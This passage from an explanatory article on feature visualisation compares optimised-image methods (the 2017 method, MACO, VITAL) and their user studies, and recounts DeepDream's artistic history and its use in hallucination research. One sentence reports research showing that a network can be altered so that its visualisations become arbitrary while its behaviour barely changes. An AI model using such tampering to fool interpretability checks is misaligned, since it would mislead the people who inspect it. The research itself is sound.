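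Guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations, (f_max + f_min)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error if all one knows is that f is a neural network. For any f and any method, there is another network with the same best and worst images and the same activations for them, on which the method is wrong by at least half the range for at least one image. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether f(x) is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the network was trained to fit a dataset does not help, nor does knowing that f is monotonic or piecewise linear.

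The problem appears even with a single filter. The example with the ring of eight pixels used the filter (−1, 2, −1), with pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The table compares this filter's responses before the ReLU with those of another filter.

| Three pixels | Filter (−1, 2, −1) | Filter (−1.5, 1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, −1 (best for both) | 4 | 4 |
| 1, −1, 1 (worst for both) | −4 | −4 |
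| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 2 |

The second filter responds to plain black at half its maximum, while the first does not respond to it. Their best and worst images don't show this difference because they reveal only the signs of the weights.

This result depends on the range of allowed images. Most programs limit each pixel separately. If the images had a fixed norm instead, as in the method of Erhan and colleagues, the best image would be a scaled copy of the filter and would distinguish the two. Together with the highest and lowest activations, that image would completely determine a linear function, but deeper layers are not linear.

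The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case. Optimised images are still informative about the networks people actually train, as the 82% accuracy in the first experiment shows. But the theorem implies that this accuracy depends on something beyond the maximum, such as the tendency of trained networks to respond in similar ways to similar pictures. That has to be checked for each kind of network.

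Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations become arbitrary pictures while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### Exploration instead of proof

A common reply to these criticisms is that optimised images are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, also titled *Feature Visualization* like the 2017 article, gives a good argument for this division. Researchers adjust the regularisation and other settings until the images look intelligible, much as a psychologist might try one analysis after another until a result becomes significant. Because the researchers selected the method for producing intelligible pictures, the pictures' intelligibility cannot be evidence that the network's features are intelligible, though the images may still be a valuable source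 of ideas.

Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using the method for exploration, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples. Olah and colleagues had given similar advice. The advice is sensible, but the experiments do not clearly show that combining the two helps. In the test with covered photographs, people who saw five photographs and four optimised images did no better than people who saw only one kind. The combination may help more when a researcher can then test an idea, as with the curve channel in mixed3b, where synthetic curves and hand-sorted patches provided evidence that the pictures alone could not.

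### Fixing the frequencies

Others have tried to improve the images. In MACO, Fel and colleagues replace the preference for low frequencies with a strict constraint. MACO sets the strength, or magnitude, of every wave to its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases, which determine where the peaks fall:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r is the fixed magnitudes and φ is the phases. High-frequency noise cannot build up, because no wave can become stronger than in an average photograph. The method needs only random crops and added noise as transformations. It relies on the finding that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

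The researchers tested MACO with 174 people, using class units from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The task was again to choose between two partly covered copies of a photograph. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than people who saw images made with the 2017 method. The 2017 group did not do significantly better than people who saw no images. This is good evidence that MACO improves on the 2017 method for class units. No group saw photographs as references, so the study does not show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

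The constraint has drawbacks. For one transformer, removing the crops and the noise raised the class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs, so the most natural image is not the one that excites the unit most. A fixed spectrum could also hide what is unusual about a unit. The best image for the ring's bright-spot channel was a row of alternating stripes, which has all its strength at a single frequency. MACO could not produce this image because it fixes the spectrum to that of an average photograph, which spreads its strength over many frequencies.

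The standard scores also tend to be higher for typical images. Six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of those from the 2017 method. But if the ResNet relied on some oddity of its training data, other networks might well fail to recognise an accurate picture of it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum.

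### Matching real activations

VITAL, the method that Görgün and colleagues developed partly to avoid repeated patterns, goes further and gives up maximisation. For each channel in several layers, it minimises

(1/n) · Σ over i of (a_(i) − r_(i))²

where a_(i) is the i-th largest of the n activations for the generated image, and r_(i) is the average i-th largest activation over 50 reference images. If two references have activations of (4, 0, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 0, 0), the target is (5, 1, 0, 0). An image with (5, 5, 5, 5) would be excellent by the channel objective, but here its error is 16.5. For a class unit, the references are random photographs of the class instead of the most exciting patches.

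The class images for ResNet-50 scored as follows. FID measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of photographs, so lower values are better.

| Measure | 2017 method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 recognises the class | 21% | 29% | 99.9% |
| CLIP recognises the class | 7% | 13% | 67% |
| FID | 422 | 361 | 59 |

CLIP recognised 69% of real photographs, so by this measure VITAL's images are almost as recognisable as photographs. The gap between the methods is questionable, though, because ResNet-50 recognised only 29% of the MACO images made for its own classes, while Fel's team found that other classifiers recognised most of the MACO images made for a similar network. The two teams used different image sizes, which may explain some of this discrepancy.

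The same doubt applies to the results for 90 channels inside ResNet-50. Görgün and colleagues estimated how often a generated image excited its channel more strongly than one of the 50 photographs that excited it most. The estimates were 56% for VITAL, 26% for MACO and 31% for the 2017 method. Geirhos and colleagues observed that images made by maximising activation usually excite a unit much more than photographs do, so the older methods probably stopped well short of a maximum in these runs.

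In the main user study, 58 people rated how well an image fitted the name of its class, rated how well a channel's image matched the photographs that excite the channel most, and described class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The descriptions are the most convincing evidence, because nobody had told the participants what to look for. The channel ratings favour VITAL, because it builds its images from the activations of the same kind of photographs that participants compared them with.

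A smaller study with 42 people used partly covered photographs. For nine channels, accuracy was 95% with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. These figures are so far above the 67% reported in 2021 that the nine cases must have been easier. The study also gives no results for people who saw photographs as references or had no references, so its results can be used to rank the three methods but not to compare them with dataset examples.

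### Realism and causes

Optimisation was supposed to leave out features that merely occur alongside the cause of an activation. Matching the visualisations to real images can bring these features back, and VITAL relies on its relevance weights to remove them.

Two experiments by Görgün and colleagues show how much the results can depend on the weights and the references. In one, they added relevance weights to the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The unweighted image showed a mushroom with a stem, but the weighted one showed only the cap and the colour of the spores, which are apparently what the network uses. The researchers describe a trade-off between making an image easy for people to understand and keeping it faithful to the network. The class results in the table come from images made without the weights.

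The second experiment added images of other things to the references for each class. With 20 such images, CLIP recognised 47% of the results, down from 67%. ResNet-50, the network under study, still recognised 99.9%, even though the pictures had changed considerably. Recognition by that network is therefore a poor check on whether everything in a picture affects its response.

Generated images that look more like real ones are easier to recognise and may well help people predict responses to photographs, but they do not show which part of the image causes the activation. Researchers could check this directly by removing the stem, the ball or the grass from the generated image and measuring how far the target's activation falls. The 2021 test does something similar with photographs, and researchers could apply it to each part of a generated image without human participants.

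### Groups and whole layers

The experiments differ in their targets as well as their methods:

| Study | Target of the images |
|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | Channels of GoogLeNet |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | Channels of GoogLeNet |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Single units, mostly channels, in nine networks |
| Geirhos and colleagues, comparison of layers | Class units of GoogLeNet |
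| Fel and colleagues, MACO | Class units of three networks |
| Görgün and colleagues, VITAL | Class units and channels |

None of these studies asked people to predict the response of a weighted group of channels or a whole layer. Borowski and colleagues list combinations of units as future work. The MACO and VITAL papers both include images for directions found by CRAFT, such as one for rabbits' ears, but only as examples. The theorem does extend to groups, because a direction objective is itself the output of a network, so we can infer as little about its other values from its maximum as we can for a single unit.

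Low scores may also partly reflect the channels tested rather than the pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the 2023 study assumed that features line up with single units. If a channel responds to both cats and cars, even a perfect picture of it will be confusing. Directions from a sparse autoencoder might do better. Testing 84 of them, the number of units tested in each network, would cost about $300, based on the 2023 paper's estimate of about $25,000 for all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units.

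It is less clear how to test a DeepDream image. One could show it to people as a reference and ask which of two photographs has the higher sum of squared activations in the layer, but a busy, high-contrast photograph might often score higher regardless of its content. The DeepDream image also depends on the starting image, so the same layer would produce many different references.

### Images for regions of the brain

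The closest thing to a measured test of a very large group of neurons comes from neuroscience. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) optimised images for whole regions of the human brain and then measured how the regions responded (*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*).

They first needed a model of the brain that had a gradient. They ran two hours of film clips through InceptionV3, took activations from 21 layers, and reduced them to about 78,000 features. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, then predicted the brain activity of people who had watched the same clips in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner. The result was a list of weights β for each region, and the objective was

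s(x) = Σ over k of β_k · f_k(x)

where f_k(x) is the value of feature k for image x. This is a direction objective that spans many layers and can give different weights to different parts of the picture. Before optimising, the researchers subtracted the average weights of all five regions, so that each image would emphasise what set its region apart.

The images for a region that responds to faces contained parts of faces, and those for a scene region looked like scenes. The researchers showed such images to two people in a scanner. Four of the five regions responded more strongly to the images made for them than to those made for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person, and only in the face region for the other. The researchers then made images from the average weights of four people and showed them to four different people. In this second group,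 the difference was significant in the face region, the body region and V3, an early visual area. By contrast, *BOLDreams* (Hussain and Uludag, 2025) optimised images for brain regions but reported only predicted responses.

The measurements show that a weighted sum of thousands of network features can be a useful optimisation target. If the optimisation had only exploited InceptionV3's sensitivity to noise, there would be little reason to expect a face region to respond more strongly to the images optimised for it than to the others. The study did not compare the images with photographs, so an ordinary picture of a face might have done as well.

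The results are much weaker evidence about the features themselves. Many of the 78,000 features are correlated, and ridge regression spreads the weight among them, so a large weight does not show that a particular feature is important. A recognisable face would also excite a face region whether InceptionV3 represents faces in one channel or across hundreds. Learning about the network would require changing the features in the weighted sum and measuring the effect on InceptionV3's own output.

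## Artistic uses

Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced DeepDream as a way of studying networks, but it is far better known as a way of making pictures. In their June 2015 post, they used optimised images to check what a network had learned about dumbbells. The dumbbells in these images had muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without an arm. They ended the post by wondering whether neural networks could become a tool for artists. Eight months later, collectors in San Francisco bid on prints of DeepDream images.

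### From an experiment to a craze

Alexander Mordvintsev worked in Zurich on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of Google's search results, and studied neural networks on the side. In *How Alexander Mordvintsev Excavated the Computer's Hidden Layers*, the historian Arthur I. Miller dates the discovery to the early hours of 18 May 2015. Mordvintsev ran a picture of a cat through the program and got a creature with extra eyes on its head and haunches and dog-like features all over its body. He posted the results on an internal website, and they spread quickly among colleagues in California, where it was still afternoon.

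The story that DeepDream was created in a single night is probably too simple. Kate Vass Galerie's *COLLECTOR'S CHOICE* traces Mordvintsev's experiments with AlexNet back to January, and one of the early pictures in Bailey (2019), *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, is dated 16 May. Although the network added an unexpected kind of detail, Mordvintsev told Bailey that the original aim was to add realistic detail to a photograph.

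Google released the code on 1 July and invited people to post their pictures with the tag #deepdream. Within a week, Vice's *Google's Psychedelic AI Art Takes Twitter by Storm* showed a Birmingham department store and a *Mad Max* film in the new style. At first, running the program required installing the Caffe software, which the artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey was "a very painful hurdle". Websites soon made this unnecessary by processing uploaded photographs, which brought in many more users but gave them less control.

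### The auction at Gray Area

The Gray Area Foundation for the Arts, a San Francisco nonprofit, and Google's research division opened an exhibition called *DeepDream: The Art of Neural Networks* on 26 February 2016. In *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, Tyka (2016) announced 29 works by artists inside and outside Google, a benefit auction for the foundation, and a symposium the next day. Mike Tyka, a sculptor and Google engineer, co-wrote the 2015 posts and had four works in the auction. The exhibitors also included Mordvintsev, Memo Akten and James "Pouff" Roberts.

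The highest price, $8,000 (Brueck 2016, in *Fortune*), was for a print by Akten. Akten's *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015) puts the total raised at $97,600. Cade Metz's report, *Google's Artificial Brain Is Pumping Out Trippy—And Pricey—Art*, uses figures from Google and gives roughly $84,000 and an audience of about 800. If all 29 works sold and nothing else contributed to these totals, the average price was between $2,900 and $3,400. One regular patron of the foundation spent a few thousand dollars on a piece and told Metz that it was the first art he had seen "that works more like a science project". Bidders at a charity auction may pay partly to support the charity, so the prices are weak evidence of what the works would have sold for on the ordinary art market.

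### Choices behind the works

Akten's print, which is 1.8 metres wide, depicts GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as an all-seeing eye. It began as a Google Maps satellite view of the agency's ring-shaped headquarters, which presumably gave the network's detectors for eyes and circles something to amplify. Akten used this image and Google's code to argue that internet companies and governments engaged in mass surveillance have paid for much of the progress in machine learning.

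For another work, *Journey through the layers of the mind* (2015), Akten used a video of his face and a network trained on more than 20,000 categories. Dog breeds make up a much smaller share of a list that long than of the 1,000 categories GoogLeNet learned.

Tyka combined several objectives in *Cellism*, a print 33 centimetres square. Google Arts & Culture lists its techniques as optimising an image for the output class "cello", style transfer and DeepDream. *Castles in the Sky With Diamonds* is much larger, at 152 by 122 centimetres, and Daily.xyz's *Mike Tyka* credits Tyka with some of the first large-scale works in "Iterative DeepDream". The name suggests that the program was run repeatedly on its own output, which would build up patterns of many sizes.

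Scale also changes what a viewer notices. In an image 20,000 pixels wide, a pattern that fills a mixed4c receptive field covers only 1.5% of the width. A landscape photographer uses this effect in *Dreaming Differently* (Discoveries in American Art). The mural-sized pictures look like ordinary scenery from a distance, and the forms that a modified version of DeepDream added are visible only close up.

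Klingemann changed the network instead. He trained one model on album covers, and because its categories included skulls, it tended to turn any face into a skull. He also tried "neural lobotomy", switching off selected activations, and got what he called "very interesting textures". If he switched off channels in the target layer, they would have dropped out of the DeepDream objective and other channels would have determined more of the picture, so switching off dog channels would be a direct way to remove dogs.

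### Video

The zoom loop produces fairly steady video without special treatment because each frame is made from the previous one. UCreative's *Google Deep Dream Is the Trippiest Thing in the Internet* describes a zoom video that started from random noise and moved to the next layer every 100 frames, or four seconds, until it reached the lowest. The video is an attractive way to see the network's layers but doesn't compare them well, since each layer after the first starts from patterns left by the previous one.

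Filmed footage is harder because every frame is a new photograph. If the program treats each frame separately, a bush may become a dog in one frame and a bird in the next, since small differences in the starting activations can grow into large ones. The usual solution is to add a proportion r of the previous frame's patterns to the new frame before optimising it. If optimisation adds an amount d to a pattern in every frame, the pattern's strength approaches

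d + r·d + r²·d + … = d/(1 − r)

With r = 0.9 this limit is 10d, and with r = 0.1 it is about 1.1d. A high proportion keeps patterns steady but can swamp the parts of the picture that do not move.

In *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017) used a program that estimates optical flow, the movement of each pixel between frames. The program keeps 90% of the patterns from earlier frames in moving areas and 10% in still ones.

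### The Hallucination Machine

Suzuki and colleagues used DeepDream to make video for an experiment on perception. Psychedelic drugs affect much more than vision, so it is difficult to tell which of their effects come from the hallucinations. The researchers' "Hallucination Machine" alters only what people see. They filmed the University of Sussex campus with a panoramic camera, applied DeepDream to every frame, and showed the result in a virtual reality headset so people could look around the altered scene.

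The researchers targeted the max pooling step inside mixed4d, which works on the output of mixed4c. They chose a fairly deep layer because they wanted vivid, complex hallucinations. A sample image from an early convolutional layer had geometric patterns, and one from mixed3b had parts of objects. The program used three image sizes, each 1.8 times larger than the one before, and 32 steps. Three minutes of video at 16 frames per second contain 2,880 frames, so if the program took 32 steps at each size, it needed about 276,000 gradient steps.

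In the first experiment, 12 people watched the altered video and the original, then rated their experience on a questionnaire developed for psychedelic states. A Bayesian analysis found differences on ten questions, including those about patterns, strangeness, vividness and the sense of space. Seven of these differences remained significant in standard tests corrected for multiple comparisons. Some of the differences are unsurprising, since almost any heavily distorted video would seem stranger than an ordinary one. A video distorted in another way would have been a more informative control.

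The researchers also compared the ratings with those of 15 people who had taken psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, in an earlier study. They concluded that the two experiences were broadly similar, but the Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for a difference with the evidence for none, give only limited support to this. The drug experience was more intense, with a Bayes factor of 3.4. For every other question compared, the factor was between 1/3 and 3, which the researchers treated as inconclusive. The study was too small to rule out differences on those questions.

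The second experiment, which tested the sense of time, had a clearer result. People on psychedelics often report that time seems distorted. While watching each kind of video, 22 new participants held down a mouse button for what they judged to be one, two or four seconds. With one person excluded, the altered video had no detectable effect on the intervals, and the Bayes factor of 0.19 favoured no difference. Strange visual experience is apparently not enough to distort the sense of time, so the drugs probably do this in some other way.

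Other groups have since used DeepDream videos as a drug-free stimulus. Greco, Gallitto and colleagues (2021), in *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes and found higher entropy, a measure of irregularity. Rastelli, Greco and colleagues (2022), in *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility*, found that people adapted better to changing demands in behavioural tasks after watching such videos. Brizzi, Pupillo and colleagues (2025), in *Cyberdelics*, examined cognitive and emotional effects. *Virtual reality and psychedelics* discusses the videos as a possible aid in treating alcohol use disorder.

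DeepDream is a poor model of some hallucinations. Suzuki (2026), in *Beyond the reducing valve*, points out that people with Parkinson's disease or dementia with Lewy bodies may see people and animals they cannot tell from real ones. Suzuki's later models of such hallucinations add a generator network, much like the learned priors that make optimised images look more realistic.

### Network, data or artist

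Many people took the pictures as a view into a machine's mind. Michael Connor, writing for Rhizome in July 2015, thought part of their appeal was the promise of letting people "see" algorithms, which the press treated as a kind of sorcery. He attributed the dogs in the pictures to the network's training data, which came from a competition with a special task on 120 breeds. Hawranke and Scherffig, in an essay on DeepDream's "taxonomic heritage", note that the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds in 2012. Five of the ten largest categories were dogs, and the Yorkshire terrier had the most pictures.

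Hawranke and Scherffig argue that the networks learned how people photograph dogs rather than what distinguishes the breeds, and that the pictures reflect a long history of sorting animals into standard types. Connor noticed that one competing team had looked for eyes and noses because dogs' bodies vary too much in shape. A classifier trained on the same photographs may have relied on heads for a similar reason, which would help explain the many eyes in the generated images.

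But the number of training pictures cannot be the whole explanation. Aaron Hertzmann's *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) observes that household objects also fill many categories but seldom appear in the images. Hertzmann suspects this is because a saxophone and an umbrella look little alike, whereas all birds have eyes and beaks. A feature that many categories share is useful to the network more often, and more starting images are likely to contain a trace of it.

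Akten gives the viewer a larger role. When the public named a typical DeepDream creature the "puppy-slug", he objected that no such thing exists. He argues that the pictures are noise with particular distributions onto which people project what they know, making each picture "a duet of a quest for meaning" between an artificial network and a biological one. This explanation is convincing for the creature's slug-like features but less so for its dog-like ones, because GoogLeNet has channels that respond to dogs' snouts in ordinary photographs.

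Changing one factor at a time shows what shapes a DeepDream picture better than looking at the finished picture does. Training GoogLeNet on scenes replaces the dogs with buildings, so the dogs depend on the training data. But a network trained on dogs can also produce pictures without them if the user picks other features, so their prominence depends on the user too. Suzuki contrasts DeepDream with ordinary visual effects because no human designed its patterns, though people still chose the layer, the image sizes and how much of each frame carried over to the next in the Hallucination Machine.

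### The complaint of sameness

By the end of 2015, people were already tiring of the style. Akten began one statement with "I know everybody hates #Deepdream", and explained that he loved "the poetry of what's happening inside the algorithm" rather than the look. Metz found that some of the works at Gray Area looked quite similar, "with their spirals and dogs and trees", although many others looked different. Bailey was harsher, arguing that once everyone has the algorithm, its effect reaches saturation and "becomes kitsch".

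One technical reason for the resemblance is that anyone who left Google's notebook at its default settings used the same network and layer. Different photographs could therefore drift towards the few patterns that this layer amplifies most easily.

Mordvintsev told Bailey that the same network contained "a beautiful universe of patterns" for people who were more selective. Bailey largely conceded the point and attributed his boredom to having used only ready-made apps. Mordvintsev's later work *DeepDream Classic 00* supports his claim. He made this field of flower-like forms in 2024 with a classifier trained on dog breeds and household objects. Sotheby's attributes the image to "amplifying just a few numbers", which sounds more like a channel or a small group of neurons than a whole layer.

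### Authorship

Mordvintsev did not think of himself as an artist in 2015. Bailey offered to buy the first DeepDream images, but they belonged to Google, which had let Mordvintsev share them under a Creative Commons licence. By 2019 Mordvintsev called himself an artist, in partnership with his wife, Iana.

Press coverage often credited the machines. Brueck called Google's systems "painters" but added that researchers and artists had supplied the images. Ross Goodwin, a graduate student, used neural networks to name Tyka's works at Gray Area. Steven Hansen, a former intern at Google's DeepMind, told Metz that the technique felt like "an advanced version of PhotoShop".

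Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led Google's machine intelligence group in Seattle, defended the art on two grounds. At the opening, he pointed to the distorted skull in a double portrait by Hans Holbein, which the painter had almost certainly traced from a projection, as proof that artists have always used the latest technology. Artnet News also quotes him as having given up the idea that art is "some peculiar thing that humans do". The network is a tool in the first argument but could be something more in the second. *Art in the Age of Machine Intelligence* calls machine intelligence "a new medium or a partner", which leaves both possibilities open.

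"Medium" is a better word for DeepDream, because the program increases an objective that somebody has set and cannot judge which photograph is worth using or which result is worth printing. How to divide the credit among people is still an open question. Akten acknowledged Mordvintsev, Tyka and Christopher Olah for the code. Connor pointed out that 20,000 to 30,000 people a year labelled pictures for ImageNet, each for a tiny payment. Their work also helped determine what the network could draw, but nobody named them.

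### After text-to-image models

Since 2022, "AI art" has mostly meant pictures that a model generates from a written description. For *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution*, Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 artists who had worked with machine learning before 2020. These artists said that the range of styles had narrowed and that the systems had become harder to reshape. They also faced suspicion from audiences and other artists. People who spent years mastering the older methods may prefer them for that reason, but online services with a text box do give artists less control. Klingemann could train a network on album covers and switch off its activations, and these services allow neither. Models with downloadable weights still allow both, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski's adaptation of feature visualisation to Stable Diffusion shows.

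Some people now see DeepDream as a forerunner of the new models. Verse, an online gallery, compares it both to prompting and to the gradual refinement of images in diffusion models. DeepDream and diffusion models both refine an image in small steps, but the comparison is loose because a diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, while DeepDream follows the gradient of a classifier that never learned to make them. Ocula's *AI Imagery Isn't What It Used to Be* describes nostalgia for early AI images, which were strange, grainy, mutant and easy to recognise, although its examples come from generators later than DeepDream.

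Mordvintsev received a Swiss AI Award in September 2025, DeepDream's tenth anniversary year, and gave a talk called "Deep Dream Decade", according to Kate Vass Galerie's *Alexander Mordvintsev wins the Swiss AI Award 2025* (2025). Sotheby's estimated *DeepDream Classic 00* at $5,000 to $7,000, close to the top price at Gray Area. In *Gradient Canvas*, a retrospective of its work with artists, Google says excitement over DeepDream led to the 2016 exhibition.

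Artists still use the language of dreaming, although the technique itself has become less popular. In June 2026 Refik Anadol's studio opened Dataland, a museum of AI art in Los Angeles, with an exhibition called *Machine Dreams: Rainforest*. The exhibition uses a model trained on more than 500 million images of nature, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2026). Anadol had earlier made an installation called *Archive Dreaming* with Tyka. Mordvintsev now also works on artificial life, and his *Dark Field Flora* (2025) is a simulation that runs live.
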